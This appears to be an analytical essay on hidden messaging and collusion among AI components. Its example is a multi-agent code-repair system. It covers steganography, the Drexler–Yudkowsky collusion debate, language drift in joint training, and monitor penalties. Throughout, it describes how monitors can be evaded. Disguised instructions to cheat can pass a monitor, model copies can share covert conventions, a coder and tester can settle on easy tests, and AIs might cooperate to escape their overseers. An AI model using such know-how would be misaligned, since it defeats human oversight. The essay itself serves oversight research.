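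According to Anderson, a warden can block a hidden channel completely by replacing the hidden information with noise, provided that the warden models the communication at least as well as the prisoners do and the hidden information can be cleanly separated from the rest. If it can't be separated, the warden can only reduce how much gets through. *Capacity of Steganographic Channels* (2008) finds that enough added noise reduces the hidden capacity to zero in its mathematical model, but a coder cannot work from a plan so noisy that every decision in it is arbitrary.

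An overseer can instead limit the planner's choice of what to say. Roger and Greenblatt suggest penalizing unusual examples where a standard one exists, and enforcing coding standards that leave fewer optional decisions. A stricter overseer could ask the planner for every repair it considers acceptable and pick one at random. This would remove the signal if the repairs were equally good, but it would also discard the planner's judgment about which repair is best, which is the reason for having a planner.

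### Ability, convention and motive

Besides room in the text, a hidden message requires a sender that can use that room without spoiling the visible text, a receiver that knows what to look for, and some reason for them to communicate secretly. Simmons's prisoners want to escape, and the usual version of the problem lets them agree on a secret key before their arrest. AI components may lack any of the ability, shared knowledge or motive required.

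*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (2024) reported that the ability to hide messages was rising in the strongest models of its day. In *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Rippin, Marshall and colleagues (2026) found that agents can now produce hidden messages that a monitor reading only their output cannot detect.

Researchers disagree about whether a component that can hide messages would have a reason to. It might never do so. But it could also acquire a reason without scheming, for example if its training rewarded results and penalized saying certain things openly.

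Rippin and colleagues model the likelihood of harmful hiding as a product of three probabilities: that an agent can build a scheme, that the agents settle on compatible ones, and that the resulting flow of information does harm. If the first probability approaches one, nearly all the protection has to come from the other two. The calculation also treats the three as independent, which is optimistic, since a more capable model may well be better at both building a scheme and guessing what its partner would choose.

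### Whether the need for a shared convention will last

Rippin and colleagues regard reaching exact agreement as the main remaining barrier. Their agents often settled on the same broad approach but seldom matched in every detail on the first attempt. The researchers treat this as a Schelling-point problem, in which people or machines that cannot communicate try to make the same choice by picking whatever stands out.

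Each added detail makes two models less likely to choose the same convention independently, but copies of one model have an advantage. Suppose a convention has five details, each with four options, and a model picks among the options with probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%. Two copies that choose independently match on one detail with probability 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52, and on all five with probability 0.52⁵, or about 4%. If the coder is instead a different model with the same spread of preferences but a different favourite on every detail, the chance of a match falls to 0.16 per detail, and to about one in 10,000 for all five.

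A 4% chance of a match gives little protection if the components can keep trying. Fifty independent attempts would produce at least one match about 86% of the time, though the copies would also need a way to tell that they had succeeded. Rippin and colleagues list repeated interaction and shared artefacts among the conditions in which the risk is greatest. The store of past solutions in Kumar and colleagues' repair system is one such artefact. *Despite Instructions* (2026) reports that agents built on the most advanced models improvise covert channels while in use. Components could also develop a convention during training, before an overseer has a boundary to watch.

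Two parties don't strictly need to agree on a secret in advance to hide messages. Anderson showed this for a warden who only reads, and left open whether it holds against one who can make limited alterations. Li and Craver (2011), in *A square-root law for active wardens*, later found a serious weakness in channels that no secret key protects, such as those that two parties use to agree on a key. The number of alterations needed to disrupt such a channel grows no faster than the square root of the length of the text. If 100 alterations are enough for a text with 10,000 places to hide something, about 1,000 are enough for one with a million, so a longer text requires changes to a smaller share of those places. The result applies to formal channels rather than conversations between language models, but it suggests that rewriting is most effective early, while components are still trying to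 establish a convention.

The barrier probably remains substantial for two different models that meet once, share no files and have their messages rewritten, but it looks temporary for copies that work together every day. Simple signals also need simpler conventions. Sending a single bit through the choice between two repairs leaves far fewer details to match than sending a key. An overseer can keep the barrier higher by using models from different developers on either side of a boundary and by erasing what each remembers between jobs. Both measures reduce convenience or performance, and models from different developers still learn from much of the same public text.

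Identical weights can also help the overseer. If two copies can find a convention just because they share weights, a third copy can find it too. The overseer can give the third copy all the information the coder had, show it the planner's message and ask what else the message might convey. Anwar and colleagues' proposed comparison would fail here, because a trusted model that already shares the convention gets as much from the message as the coder does. Asking the third copy directly could still work, but only if it reports what it finds. Because it has the planner's weights, it may also share whatever tendency led the planner to hide the meaning.

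## The theoretical dispute over whether components would collude

An overseer who suspects that two components are exchanging hidden messages can ask a third to check on them, but the check is worthless if the third colludes with them. Researchers debated this problem before anyone used teams of language models to repair software. Many assumed that very capable AI systems assigned to watch one another would cooperate against the people who assigned them. Drexler rejected this assumption in his 2019 report, where section 20 is titled "Collusion among superintelligent oracles can readily be avoided".

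An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions, and a superintelligent one answers them far better than people can. Drexler wanted to get reliable answers from a group of oracles without trusting any one of them, and to use those answers to make AI safer. The idea predates his report, and in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (Drexler, 2025) he recalls that around 1990 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky urged him to publish it.

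### Six conditions each way

Drexler treats collusion as a problem in elementary game theory. Whether components benefit from colluding depends on the circumstances, most of which developers choose. In 2019 he listed five conditions that help collusion and five contrasting ones that disrupt it. He added a sixth pair, on communication, when he republished the argument on the online forum LessWrong in 2022. He also argued that ordinary engineering tends to produce the disruptive conditions for reasons unrelated to collusion.

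| Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion | Why developers might choose the disruptive condition anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Few actors | Many actors | Several systems proposing alternatives give better answers |
| Partial collusion is enough | A single defector can spoil it | Varied critics catch more bad answers, and any one of them can object |
| Similar actors, for example with shared histories and aims | Different histories, opposed aims | Proposers and critics compete by the nature of their jobs |
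| Any actor can communicate with any other | Information flows through limited channels | Fewer connections mean fewer unwanted dependencies |
| Repeated decisions, with actions that others can observe | Single decisions, mostly unobserved | A fixed model that treats each problem afresh gives stable results |
| The actors all know that these conditions hold | The actors lack shared knowledge of their situation | Training gives each system the information its own task needs |

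Suppose the planner in the software-repair system tries to get a security hole into the accountant's program. The coder has to write it, the tester has to avoid testing for it, and the reviewer has to pass it, so the plot needs four participants, or thirteen if there are ten reviewers and any of them can stop the repair. Drexler wants conditions under which collusion would be a losing strategy for even the most self-interested system, so the reviewers don't have to be especially honest.

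The condition on repeated decisions relies on a trained model being a fixed function unless somebody retrains it. The model starts each call with no memory of the last, so it cannot negotiate. It cannot make an offer and wait for a reply, or punish a partner that broke a promise. Developers can also deny components a shared clock, which they often do anyway to make results reproducible. Without one, components would struggle to act at an agreed moment.

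This describes a component that receives one job and nothing else. An agent that works for days and keeps notes is different, because its notes become part of its next input. The store of past solutions in Kumar and colleagues' repair system works the same way. Components with such records can bargain without any change to the models' weights. Training can also make bargaining unnecessary, because a planner can rely on a reviewer that has already learned never to report a certain kind of fault.

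The claim about ordinary engineering holds better for some conditions than for others. Kumar and colleagues' system restricts what each component sees and which others it can address, but it is small, with one critic and the same model in every role. *The Open Agency Model*, a later statement of Drexler's approach, allows for this arrangement because it defines roles and relationships rather than the systems that fill them. Large, highly capable models could fill any or all of the roles. Dividing the work therefore does not by itself produce the differences between components that Drexler's argument needs.

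### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, replied to Drexler on LessWrong in 2022. He imagined 20 entities much smarter than people that would all do better by cooperating than by betraying one another. He saw "a certain hubris" in expecting to arrange their circumstances so that they would choose betrayal. They would be looking for a way to get the better outcome, and might find one their designers had missed.

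Yudkowsky suggested that the systems could cooperate without bargaining. Each could consider a range of possible partners, work out how each would reason, and cooperate if it expected enough cooperation in return. They would not need similar goals, because they would gain from working together unless their goals were exact opposites or something equally unusual. People could not take part, because they could not predict the systems' reasoning well enough. Yudkowsky added that anyone who could predict it would not need an elaborate group of AIs and could negotiate with just one.

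A small calculation shows where this conflicts with Drexler's case for large numbers. Suppose ten reviewers would all like a plot to succeed, and success is worth 1 to each of them. A reviewer that reports the plot gets 0. One that stays silent while another reports it gets −9, perhaps because developers stop using any model they catch in a deception. If each of the other nine stays silent with probability q, independently of the rest, then staying silent is worth

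q⁹ − 9(1 − q⁹)

which is positive only if q⁹ is above 0.9, so q has to be above about 98.8%. With only one other reviewer, 90% would be enough. Each additional reviewer raises the level of confidence that silence requires, as Drexler's argument implies. Yudkowsky's answer is that very capable systems could reach that level by modelling one another. Neither writer offered a way to estimate q for any actual system.

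Another participant in the discussion argued that AI systems with far-reaching ambitions would be rivals, since only one could get what it wanted. Yudkowsky endorsed the reply that rivals can still share an interest in escaping their overseers. Suppose control is worth 1 to whichever of two systems gets it, while losing and being shut down are both worth 0. If the two escape and then toss a coin for control, each can expect 0.5. If they stay loyal and their overseers shut them both down, each gets 0. They would be indifferent only if each disliked the other's victory as much as it valued its own, which would make the coin toss worth 0 on average.

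But an overseer can change these numbers by offering to keep in service any system that exposes the plot. A system that values staying in service at more than 0.5 then does better by reporting. The offer works only if the system believes it and has goals the overseer can satisfy.

Yudkowsky also thought that using AIs to detect one another's deceptions was dangerous in itself, because such systems have to think about minds, adversaries and deceit. He considered it safer, though still likely to fail, to build one system that thinks about a single engineering problem, with an alarm that goes off if it starts thinking about minds. Any AI monitor that looks for collusion needs the knowledge he wanted to keep out of the system. This is a drawback of the method, although a language model trained on human writing will already have learned a good deal about deception.

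### Drexler's reply

Drexler thought his critics had the burden of proof backwards. He claimed that some arrangements of capable systems would not collude, so anyone rejecting the whole approach would have to show that all or nearly all of them would. He asked for "something like a theorem", and cited Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, who had written in 2015 that the case for robust collusion rested on many unstated assumptions. Yudkowsky did not expect a formal proof either. He accepted that some possible set of 20 superintelligences would include a defector, but thought the harder question was which of the possible systems today's training methods could produce.

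A developer has to answer that narrower question about one particular system. Adam Jermyn, who took part in the same discussion, argued that because people have to choose which approaches to pursue, evidence about how likely collusion is matters even if it falls short of proof. Drexler agreed that such considerations need weighing. His argument gives good reason to investigate divided systems, but even if a safe arrangement exists, a given team may not have built one.

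The deeper disagreement is about what a capable AI system is. Drexler, in *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, objects that the term "superintelligences" treats intelligence as a thing, like a mind, when it is a property, like skill at prediction. He argues that a system can perform a task at a superintelligent level without wanting anything beyond the task, and that such a system has nothing to gain from colluding. His example is language models, which learn to predict text and can imitate an agent with goals without necessarily having any. He means the argument to hold even for highly capable systems, in the right conditions.

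Drexler had a separate answer for anyone who still assumed the systems would have dangerous goals. A system clever enough to infer that others like itself exist should also infer that others unlike it exist, some of them acting as judges or competitors. It should then see that a deception that depends on all of them is risky. This argument counters Yudkowsky's picture if the group contains judges with different aims and those judges would not also find a joint plan attractive.

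His point about language models has become less reassuring since 2022. Developers now also train the models with rewards for completing long tasks, which may give them more stable aims than predicting text does. Drexler acknowledged in 2023 that a model able to imitate many kinds of people could readily try to act like the worst of them, whether or not that was rational. A component might therefore join a plot because the situation resembles one in a story, even if it has no goal of its own to advance. Game theory would be a poor guide to whether such a component would stay silent about the plot, because its choice would not depend on the payoff.

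### Ten reviewers and one reviewer ten times

Suppose ten reviewers examine a repair with a planted security hole, and any one of them can block the repair. Each has only a 20% chance of reporting the hole. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten stay silent is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so they block the repair about 89% of the time. This illustrates Drexler's claim that a system can be trustworthy when its parts are not. But if the ten are copies that always decide alike, they act as one reviewer, and all of them stay silent 80% of the time.

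Most real groups probably fall somewhere in between. Let c be the share of cases in which all the reviewers decide as one, and suppose that in the remaining cases they decide independently. With n reviewers, the chance that nobody reports is

0.8c + (1 − c) × 0.8ⁿ

| Reviewers | All silent if independent | All silent if they decide as one in a quarter of cases | All silent if they always decide as one |
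|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 68% | 80% |
| 10 | 11% | 28% | 80% |
| 100 | About 1 in 5 billion | 20% | 80% |

Even a moderate correlation limits how much adding reviewers can help. If the reviewers act as a single reviewer in a quarter of cases, the chance that all of them stay silent never falls below 20%, however many the developer adds. Reducing that share, c, to a tenth would lower the limit to 8%. So an overseer who already has ten reviewers may gain more by replacing some of them with a different model than by adding 90 more copies of the same one.

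Much of the disagreement between Drexler and Yudkowsky is about c. Drexler expects differences in training, information and roles to keep it low. The systems Yudkowsky describes raise it by reasoning about one another, even if they come from different developers. Copies of one model may start with a high c even without that reasoning.

Jermyn objected to Drexler that a copy of a model has no reason to betray another copy if it treats the other's choice as its own, and that nobody knew how to train a model to regard its copy as a separate party. He also doubted that developers could restrict communication between models on the internet, and noted that language models share much of their knowledge. Drexler replied that each objection applied only to some models or channels, and to only one of his six mechanisms.

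That reply works only if the remaining mechanisms can prevent collusion on their own, and using copies of one model weakens several of them at once. Because copies share weights, they may make the same choice without communicating, even in a single decision that nobody else observes. *ChatGPT-4 is more unified than one would have expected*, a contribution to a later online debate, counts the use of identical copies as evidence for Yudkowsky's view of AI over Drexler's. The discussion also notes that the copies do not persist independently, so Drexler's point about memory could still hold if developers do not add external memory.

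Drexler accepted that, for some purposes, a system has to treat several copies as a single source of information, so the ten identical reviewers in the example would count as one. He still thought some restrictions would work on copies. Limits on communication can stop them from coordinating on anything that requires new shared knowledge. Developers can also re-run a component from a saved state with different inputs and look for inconsistent answers. The component would not remember the earlier attempts, so only the examiner could learn from them.

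Developers can also try to make copies differ through further training and different instructions, as Drexler suggested. Instructions alone may change how a reviewer writes more than which faults it misses. An overseer can check this by planting known faults in ordinary repairs and measuring how often reviewers miss the same ones. Suppose each of ten reviewers misses 80% of the planted faults. If all ten miss the same fault 11% of the time, their errors look independent. If all ten miss it 40% of the time, c is about 42% under the simple model above. But the test only measures how reviewers handle planted faults. Reviewers that recognize a test could report every planted fault and still fail to report a real plot.

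Agents working on the same problems do not always act together. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, mentions a Google DeepMind study of 100 agents in which some cheated and others did not.

### How many have to stay silent

The ten reviewers are useful because one report is enough to stop the repair. If the overseer acts only when at least three reviewers object, the hole gets through about 68% of the time, even though the reviewers decide independently. The conspirators can then tolerate two defectors, which moves the system towards what Drexler calls insensitivity to defectors.

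An overseer may have good reason to require more than one report. Suppose each reviewer wrongly objects to 2% of honest repairs. If one objection is enough to hold up a repair, ten independent reviewers will hold up about 18% of honest repairs. If three objections are required, the share falls below one in a thousand. Developers will be tempted to raise the threshold for the ordinary engineering purpose of reducing false alarms, but doing so also makes collusion easier.

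This also helps to explain a counterexample from human politics. In reply to Drexler, one participant cited *The Dictator's Handbook*, by the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith. Dictators purge their inner circles to keep them small, because a rebel can more easily gather enough supporters for a coup in a large circle. Drexler answered that defectors make large conspiracies harder even among people, and that deliberate diversity could almost guarantee that AI systems fail to share aims. Both can be right, because a coup needs only a critical mass and can survive a few loyalists, so a larger circle gives the rebel more potential recruits. When any one reviewer can stop a plot, every reviewer has to join it, and adding reviewers adds potential defectors.

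An intermediate position in the online debate is that developers can make collusion very unlikely, as Drexler argues, but only with large groups of AIs and considerable care. On this view, Yudkowsky is right about two AIs with no other constraints, and the probability that they collude approaches 1 as they become superintelligent. This would apply, for example, to safety by debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides of a question.

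Two independent reviewers in the table stay silent 64% of the time, so this point has some merit even without superintelligence. Many current systems are closer to the pair than to the large group. A coder and a single critic running on the same model have few of Drexler's protections, so the developer of such a system cannot rely on his argument for reassurance as the developer of a large and varied system can.

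### Collusion without messages

So far the reviewers have needed only to stay silent. Economists have long studied a more active form of cooperation that also requires no messages. Two shops can keep their prices high without discussing them if each can see the other's prices and expects undercutting to start a price war.

Suppose n sellers of the same product share a total profit of 1 in each round, as long as all of them keep the price high. A seller that undercuts the others takes the whole profit once. The others then cut their prices too, and nobody earns anything afterwards. If δ is the probability that another round follows, keeping the price high is worth

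(1/n)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = 1 / [n(1 − δ)]

on average, while undercutting is worth 1. The high price can therefore last if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

To sustain collusion, two sellers need at least a 50% chance of another round, and ten sellers need 90%. If there is only one round, each seller does better by undercutting the others. This result supports Drexler's view that many actors and one-off decisions both disrupt collusion. Collusion also requires the sellers to see one another's prices, since they can't punish a price cut they don't notice.

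Copies might collude even without repeated rounds. If a seller assumes that its copy will make the same choice it does, it expects half the profit from keeping the price high and roughly nothing from undercutting, so it keeps the price high even in a single round. This is Jermyn's objection applied to a market, and erasing memories between rounds would not answer it.

In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that quite simple software can learn to collude. They put pricing programs that learned by trial and error into a simulated market, without instructing them to cooperate or letting them communicate. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price. When one undercut the others, they lowered their prices for a while and then gradually returned to the higher ones.

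This complicates both sides of the argument. The programs colluded without modeling one another's reasoning, so collusion does not require the intelligence that Yudkowsky described. They also had nothing much like a mind with goals, so Drexler cannot dismiss the danger just by showing that components lack minds. But they learned to collude by meeting repeatedly in a market where each could observe the others' prices, and Drexler warns against exactly those conditions in his list.

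Language models can also coordinate through what they observe, as when sellers in Anthropic's pricing game matched prices without communicating directly. Matching prices doesn't prove collusion, because competing sellers do it too. To detect collusion, economists look at whether prices stay above the competitive level and how sellers respond when one of them undercuts the others.

Something similar could happen in the repair system if a developer keeps retraining the coder and the tester and rewards each for the number of jobs it completes. Hard tests slow both down, so the tester could learn to write easy tests and the coder to write code that only just passes them, without either suggesting it to the other. Every message between them would be a genuine test or a genuine patch, so a search for hidden codes would find nothing.

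An overseer who only reads messages could still catch this by checking whether the tests would detect the fault the accountant complained about. Looking for signs of an agreement would not help. The overseer can also replace the tester's easy tests with hard ones for a few jobs and watch how the coder responds. If the coder becomes less cooperative and then returns to normal, the two may have been relying on each other the way the pricing programs did. If nothing changes, the overseer has learned less, because two copies that merely share a habit have no need to punish each other.

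Reading messages is more useful when a plot depends on facts that the components did not learn in training, such as the overseer's absence on Friday, because the coder has to get those facts from somewhere. But Drexler did not want to depend on people understanding everything that passes between components. He agreed with a critic that people may be unable to interpret a message even if it is in human language. He expected other AI systems to be able to explain such messages, and thought the method worth pursuing but unwise to rely on.

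## Training experiments on what happens to messages

The planner and the coder in the software-repair system can write to each other in ordinary English because both learned it from human writing. Joint training rewards them for the finished repair, so the planner's wording shifts towards whatever makes the repair succeed, and engineers may no longer be able to read it. Researchers have run joint-training experiments since 2016, mostly with models far smaller than today's. In some of them, messages that began as English soon stopped resembling it. The experiments also suggest ways to prevent this, at least one of which also improved performance.

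### What each part of a reward does to a message

A simple objective for joint training is

J = R − λL − μA

averaged over many jobs. R is 1 if the repair passes its tests and 0 if it fails. L is the number of tokens in the planner's message. A is 1 if a monitor objects to the message and 0 if it does not. The developer chooses λ, the price of a token, and μ, the penalty for an objection.

Suppose the planner could also get a repair to pass the tests by telling the coder to hard-code the expected totals. The invented figures below compare four messages, with λ = 0.002 and μ = 0.5.

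| Message | Repairs that pass | Tokens | Monitor objects | Task reward only | With length cost | With length cost and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest instruction in English | 80% | 60 | 2% | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Honest instruction in private shorthand | 80% | 8 | 30% | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Open instruction to cheat | 98% | 60 | 90% | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.41 |
| Instruction to cheat in innocent wording | 96% | 60 | 5% | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

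With task reward alone, the message that openly tells the coder to cheat scores highest, and honest English scores no higher than honest shorthand. Adding the length penalty puts shorthand ahead of English, because the coder doesn't need the extra words. The length penalty would also remove the warning about the tax calculation if no test covers tax. Adding the penalty for objections then makes the open instruction to cheat score lowest and puts English ahead of shorthand again.

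The penalty therefore works as long as the disguised instruction never comes up in training. If it does, it scores highest, and the penalty leads the components to hide the cheating rather than stop. Raising μ above about 5.3 would make honest English score highest again, because the monitor flags 5% of the disguised messages and only 2% of the honest ones. But a better disguise, flagged only 2% of the time, would defeat a penalty of any size.

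### Twenty-four codes that work equally well

Suppose a fault can be in the code that handles dates, tax, rounding or currency, and the planner may send the coder one of the words "date", "tax", "rounding" and "currency". The two earn a reward when the coder opens the right file. The planner can assign a different word to each fault in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways, each of which is a code. Any of these codes earns the full reward if the coder learns it too.

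An engineer would understand only one of these ways of assigning meanings to words. In each of the others, at least two words have changed meanings, so "tax" might mean a fault in the dates. Every message would still be an English word, so a monitor that only checked vocabulary would not detect the change.

If the components started from random settings and each code were equally likely to emerge, they would end up with English about 4% of the time. Starting from English makes that outcome much more likely, because a small change on one side loses reward. If the planner swaps two words and the coder does not adjust, half the repairs fail, assuming the four faults are equally common. But in real work English instructions sometimes fail, and a private convention that works slightly better or uses fewer tokens earns more reward.

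Developers can add a penalty for departing from the starting model. The departure is measured in bits of relative entropy, which Cachin also used for hidden messages. Suppose the starting planner uses the ordinary word 97% of the time and each of the other three 1% of the time. Always using the ordinary word is then a departure of log₂(1/0.97), or 0.04 bits per message, and always using a particular wrong word is a departure of log₂(1/0.01), or 6.6 bits. A code with two words swapped averages about 3.3 bits, so even a tiny penalty per bit makes English the best of the 24 codes. If a swapped code raised the task reward by 0.1, the penalty would have to exceed about 0.03 per bit for English to remain the best.

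### Agents that started without a language

The earliest of these experiments used small networks that had not learned a human language. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) recounts how researchers in 2016 jointly trained agents on cooperative tasks, and the agents invented their own signals when they had to share information to succeed. Mordatch and Abbeel then found that populations of agents with common goals could develop compositional signals, in which separate symbols stand for separate parts of the meaning, such as a colour and a shape. An observer who works out the symbol for "red" in one message can recognize it in the next.

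Kottur and colleagues found the opposite, with agents that came close to perfect scores using signals that were not compositional and that people could hardly interpret. The messages for "red square" and "red circle" might then have nothing in common, so an observer would have to learn each one separately. We can infer little from these agents about how fast a language model would abandon English, but the result does confirm that a high score is not evidence of a readable code.

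### Agents that started with English

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained agents to bargain in English over books, hats and balls. The agents learned from 5,808 negotiations between people, then practised against each other for points. When the researchers updated both agents during practice, the dialogue diverged from human language, so they kept one fixed. They mention the divergence in one sentence, without measurements.

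Two years later, Lee, Cho and Kiela designed a task to measure this drift in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019). One agent translated French captions into English, and another translated that English into German. Both could already translate when joint training began. During joint training, the German agent learned to produce the correct German caption from whatever message it received, and the English agent received a higher reward when its message made that caption more likely. The reward did not measure the quality of the English. The captions also existed in English, so the researchers could compare each message with the English version using BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely a translation matches a reference.

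| Training | English score | German score |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Only the German agent learns | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both learn, task reward only | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Both learn, with a reward for plausible English | 21.6 to 25.1 | 26.9 to 27.7 |
| Both learn, with rewards for plausible English and for matching a picture | 23.7 to 26.2 | 27.8 to 28.1 |

With task reward only, the German translations' score rose by eight points, while the English messages' score fell by more than half. The English score would also fall if the messages were good translations in different words, but a separate language model rated them as highly un-English. Most of the damage was unnecessary, because training only the German agent produced about three-quarters of the improvement and left the messages unchanged.

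Messages also grew far too long at first. Nothing rewarded the English agent for stopping, so it kept repeating the same token until Lee and colleagues capped each message at the length of the French sentence. Messages can fill with noise when nothing limits their length, though penalizing length can push them into shorthand.

In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) trained a general language model with task rewards in games between agents and sorted the resulting language drift into types. According to Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, the drift included words that changed meaning. The 24-code example shows the same kind of change, which an overseer may find harder to notice than gibberish.

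### Joint training with recent language models

The networks in those studies were tiny by present standards. *Learning to Communicate* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used language models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. In its system, DiffMAS, a planner outlines a solution, a critic comments on it, a refiner revises it and a solver answers. All four are the same model with different instructions. The first three use latent handoffs, passing on internal numbers instead of text, so their messages contain no English that could drift. Training compares the solver's answer with the correct one and adjusts a small set of added weights. It used as few as 50 examples for programming and 210 for mathematics.

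Across five models and six tests, DiffMAS matched or beat both a single agent and an untrained system in which the same four roles communicated in text. With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it solved 76.7% of the problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, while each alternative solved 50%. With the largest model, the gains over a single agent were smaller, at 3.3 percentage points on AIME 2024 and zero on AIME 2025.

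Yu and colleagues also trained the 8-billion-parameter model as a single agent on the same examples, then used it in the four roles with ordinary text messages. This comparison helps separate the effect of training from the effect of abandoning text.

| Test | Text, no training | Text, trained | Internal numbers, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 50.0% | 76.7% | 76.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3% | 50.0% | 56.7% |
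| GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions) | 43.4% | 53.5% | 60.1% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 84.2% | 81.2% | 85.8% |

Training accounts for the whole gain on AIME 2024 and about 60% of it on GPQA-Diamond. On the other two tests, systems that communicated in text did worse with training than without it. Systems that did not use text scored about five to seven points higher than those trained with text on three of the four tests, but each AIME competition has only 30 problems, so the difference on AIME 2025 is two problems.

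It is also unclear how much the messages themselves contributed. When Yu and colleagues replaced the planner's and critic's contributions with zeros during training, the system still solved 70% of AIME 2024. Removing different agents caused similar losses, which they take as a sign that the solver can use every agent's work equally well. But the loss was two problems out of 30, which also suggests that most of the gain on this test did not depend on what the planner and critic passed on.

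The paper is also inconsistent about what training changed. A figure caption describes updates to the final agent only, but an appendix describes the training signal flowing back to the earlier agents and changing how they encode information. If only the final agent learns, it is adapting to messages that training has not changed, which is much less than joint training.

There appears to be no published study in which researchers jointly trained components at frontier scale. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, includes communication between agents that drifts "beyond human legibility" among the failures it covers. This is a judgment about risk, and no one has published how often this drift occurs in the most capable models.

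### An argument about shared habits of thought

Pierucci and colleagues expect two pressures in joint training to change more than the wording of messages. One is compression, since cooperating agents need to preserve only the distinctions their partners use. The other is co-adaptation, in which the sender's and receiver's internal representations change together until a short signal reliably produces the right state in the receiver. A message could then stay grammatical while its effect depended on something no human reader could recover from it.

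For example, after thousands of jobs together, the coder might respond to "keep it minimal" by skipping input checks, leaving the log files alone and reusing old tests. An engineer would read the phrase as a remark about style.

Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments by Ohmer and colleagues on small communication games, in which agents came to represent more strongly the attributes that their signals distinguished, and partners' representations grew more alike. Nobody has yet tested whether this extends to language models, or the stronger claim that components might converge on distinctions for which people have no concept. The "keep it minimal" problem does not depend on that stronger claim, because every item on the coder's list is easy to describe. An overseer could discover the list by sending the phrase to the coder in many different jobs and recording what changes.

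### Evidence from models that write to themselves

A chain of thought resembles a message from a model to itself. The model uses the same weights to write and read it, so training changes both abilities together, much as it would for two copies of one model in a repair system. Sullivan and Koller study what happens to this text under reinforcement learning with verifiable reward, which rewards a model only for a correct final answer. They define drift as the average relative entropy between human text and the model's text, in both the reasoning and the answer.

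Sullivan and Koller prove that rewarding only the answer sets no upper limit on how far a model's reasoning can drift from human language, because the drift itself doesn't reduce the reward. Training a model to imitate fixed examples does set a limit, because the model has to stay close to the examples. Sullivan and Koller note that permitting drift is different from causing it.

A further theorem states that any fixed limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. Drift can increase when only the model's answers change, so the theorem does not prove that keeping reasoning readable must reduce performance. Suppose people divide evenly between two answers to a question. A model that gives the right one 99% of the time is 2.3 bits from the human pattern. At 99.9% it is 4.0 bits away, and at 100% the distance is infinite, even though its reasoning has not changed. Sullivan and Koller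 answer that if the same reasoning now leads to a different answer, its meaning for the model must have changed. That is plausible for problems on which human reasoning usually goes wrong. But they do not say how quickly reward falls as the limit tightens, and the loss could be negligible.

Their experiments trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics, with five runs per model for each method. To measure legibility, they showed other small models part of the reasoning without the question and asked them to guess the answer. For Llama and Gemma, which could barely solve the problems before training, reasoning from the reward-trained versions was harder to follow than reasoning from versions trained to imitate worked examples. This held when they compared versions with similar accuracy. For Qwen, which could already solve many of the problems, there was almost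 no difference. They conclude that drift comes from learning something new, but three small models and one set of problems are weak evidence for a general rule.

If the rule holds, components would be most likely to drift on the hard jobs for which developers most want joint training. Separate training runs of Llama and Gemma also drifted in different directions, so models that started from the same weights and saw the same problems read one another's reasoning less well. An overseer who wants a third copy to interpret the planner's messages should therefore use a copy of the trained coder, because a model from another training run may have learned a different way of encoding messages.

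Larger models have shown some of the same effects. Sullivan and Koller describe DeepSeek's finding that a reward-trained model mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and that penalizing this made the text more readable but reduced performance. They also cite Jose (2025), who found that removing illegible passages from the reasoning of frontier models made their results considerably worse, so the models were apparently using those passages.

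None of these experiments includes a monitor that flags messages. OpenAI studied penalties for visible bad reasoning in a March 2025 paper whose title refers to "the risks of promoting obfuscation". The risk, as in the table of four messages, is that a penalty on what the monitor sees favours a better disguise. It probably applies to handoff messages too, but in a different form. A single model under such a penalty can leave the incriminating sentence out, whereas a planner has to find wording that the coder will act on and the monitor will pass. Joint training makes this easier because the coder can learn the new wording at the same time.

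*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (November 2025) describes a risk for developers who penalize only the final output and leave the reasoning alone. The same weights produce both, so an update that changes the output can also change the reasoning. In the repair system, the same thing could happen if the planner and coder share weights and a developer penalizes suspicious-looking patches, because the update would also alter the model that writes the plans. If the two have separate weights and the penalty updates only the coder, the planner's messages stay as they were.

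### Ways to keep messages readable

The simplest protection is to train components separately. If the planner learns from examples of good plans and the coder from examples of good repairs, neither gains anything from a private convention. The trained text system of Yu and colleagues used roughly this approach, and its deficit of up to seven points is the closest available estimate of how much performance separate training loses. The planner also never learns which instructions its coder tends to misread. A developer who then scores plans by whether the coder's repair passes reintroduces part of the joint reward.

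If the planner does need to learn from results, the developer can keep the coder fixed. If the fixed coder reads "tax" as tax, only one of the 24 codes earns full marks. Lewis and colleagues trained their bargaining agents with a fixed partner, adding a round of imitating human dialogue after every four rounds of practice, and people could still converse with the agents.

But a sender can also learn the weaknesses of a fixed receiver. With practice, the bargaining agent went from an even score against its fixed partner to a lead of 7.1 points to 4.2. Against people, it scored slightly lower than the agent that had not practised, averaging 4.3 points to 4.7, and reached a deal less often. The fixed partner gave in too easily, which may be why the learned strategy worked less well on people. Some agents also learned to deceive in readable English, feigning interest in a worthless item so that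 they could concede it later.

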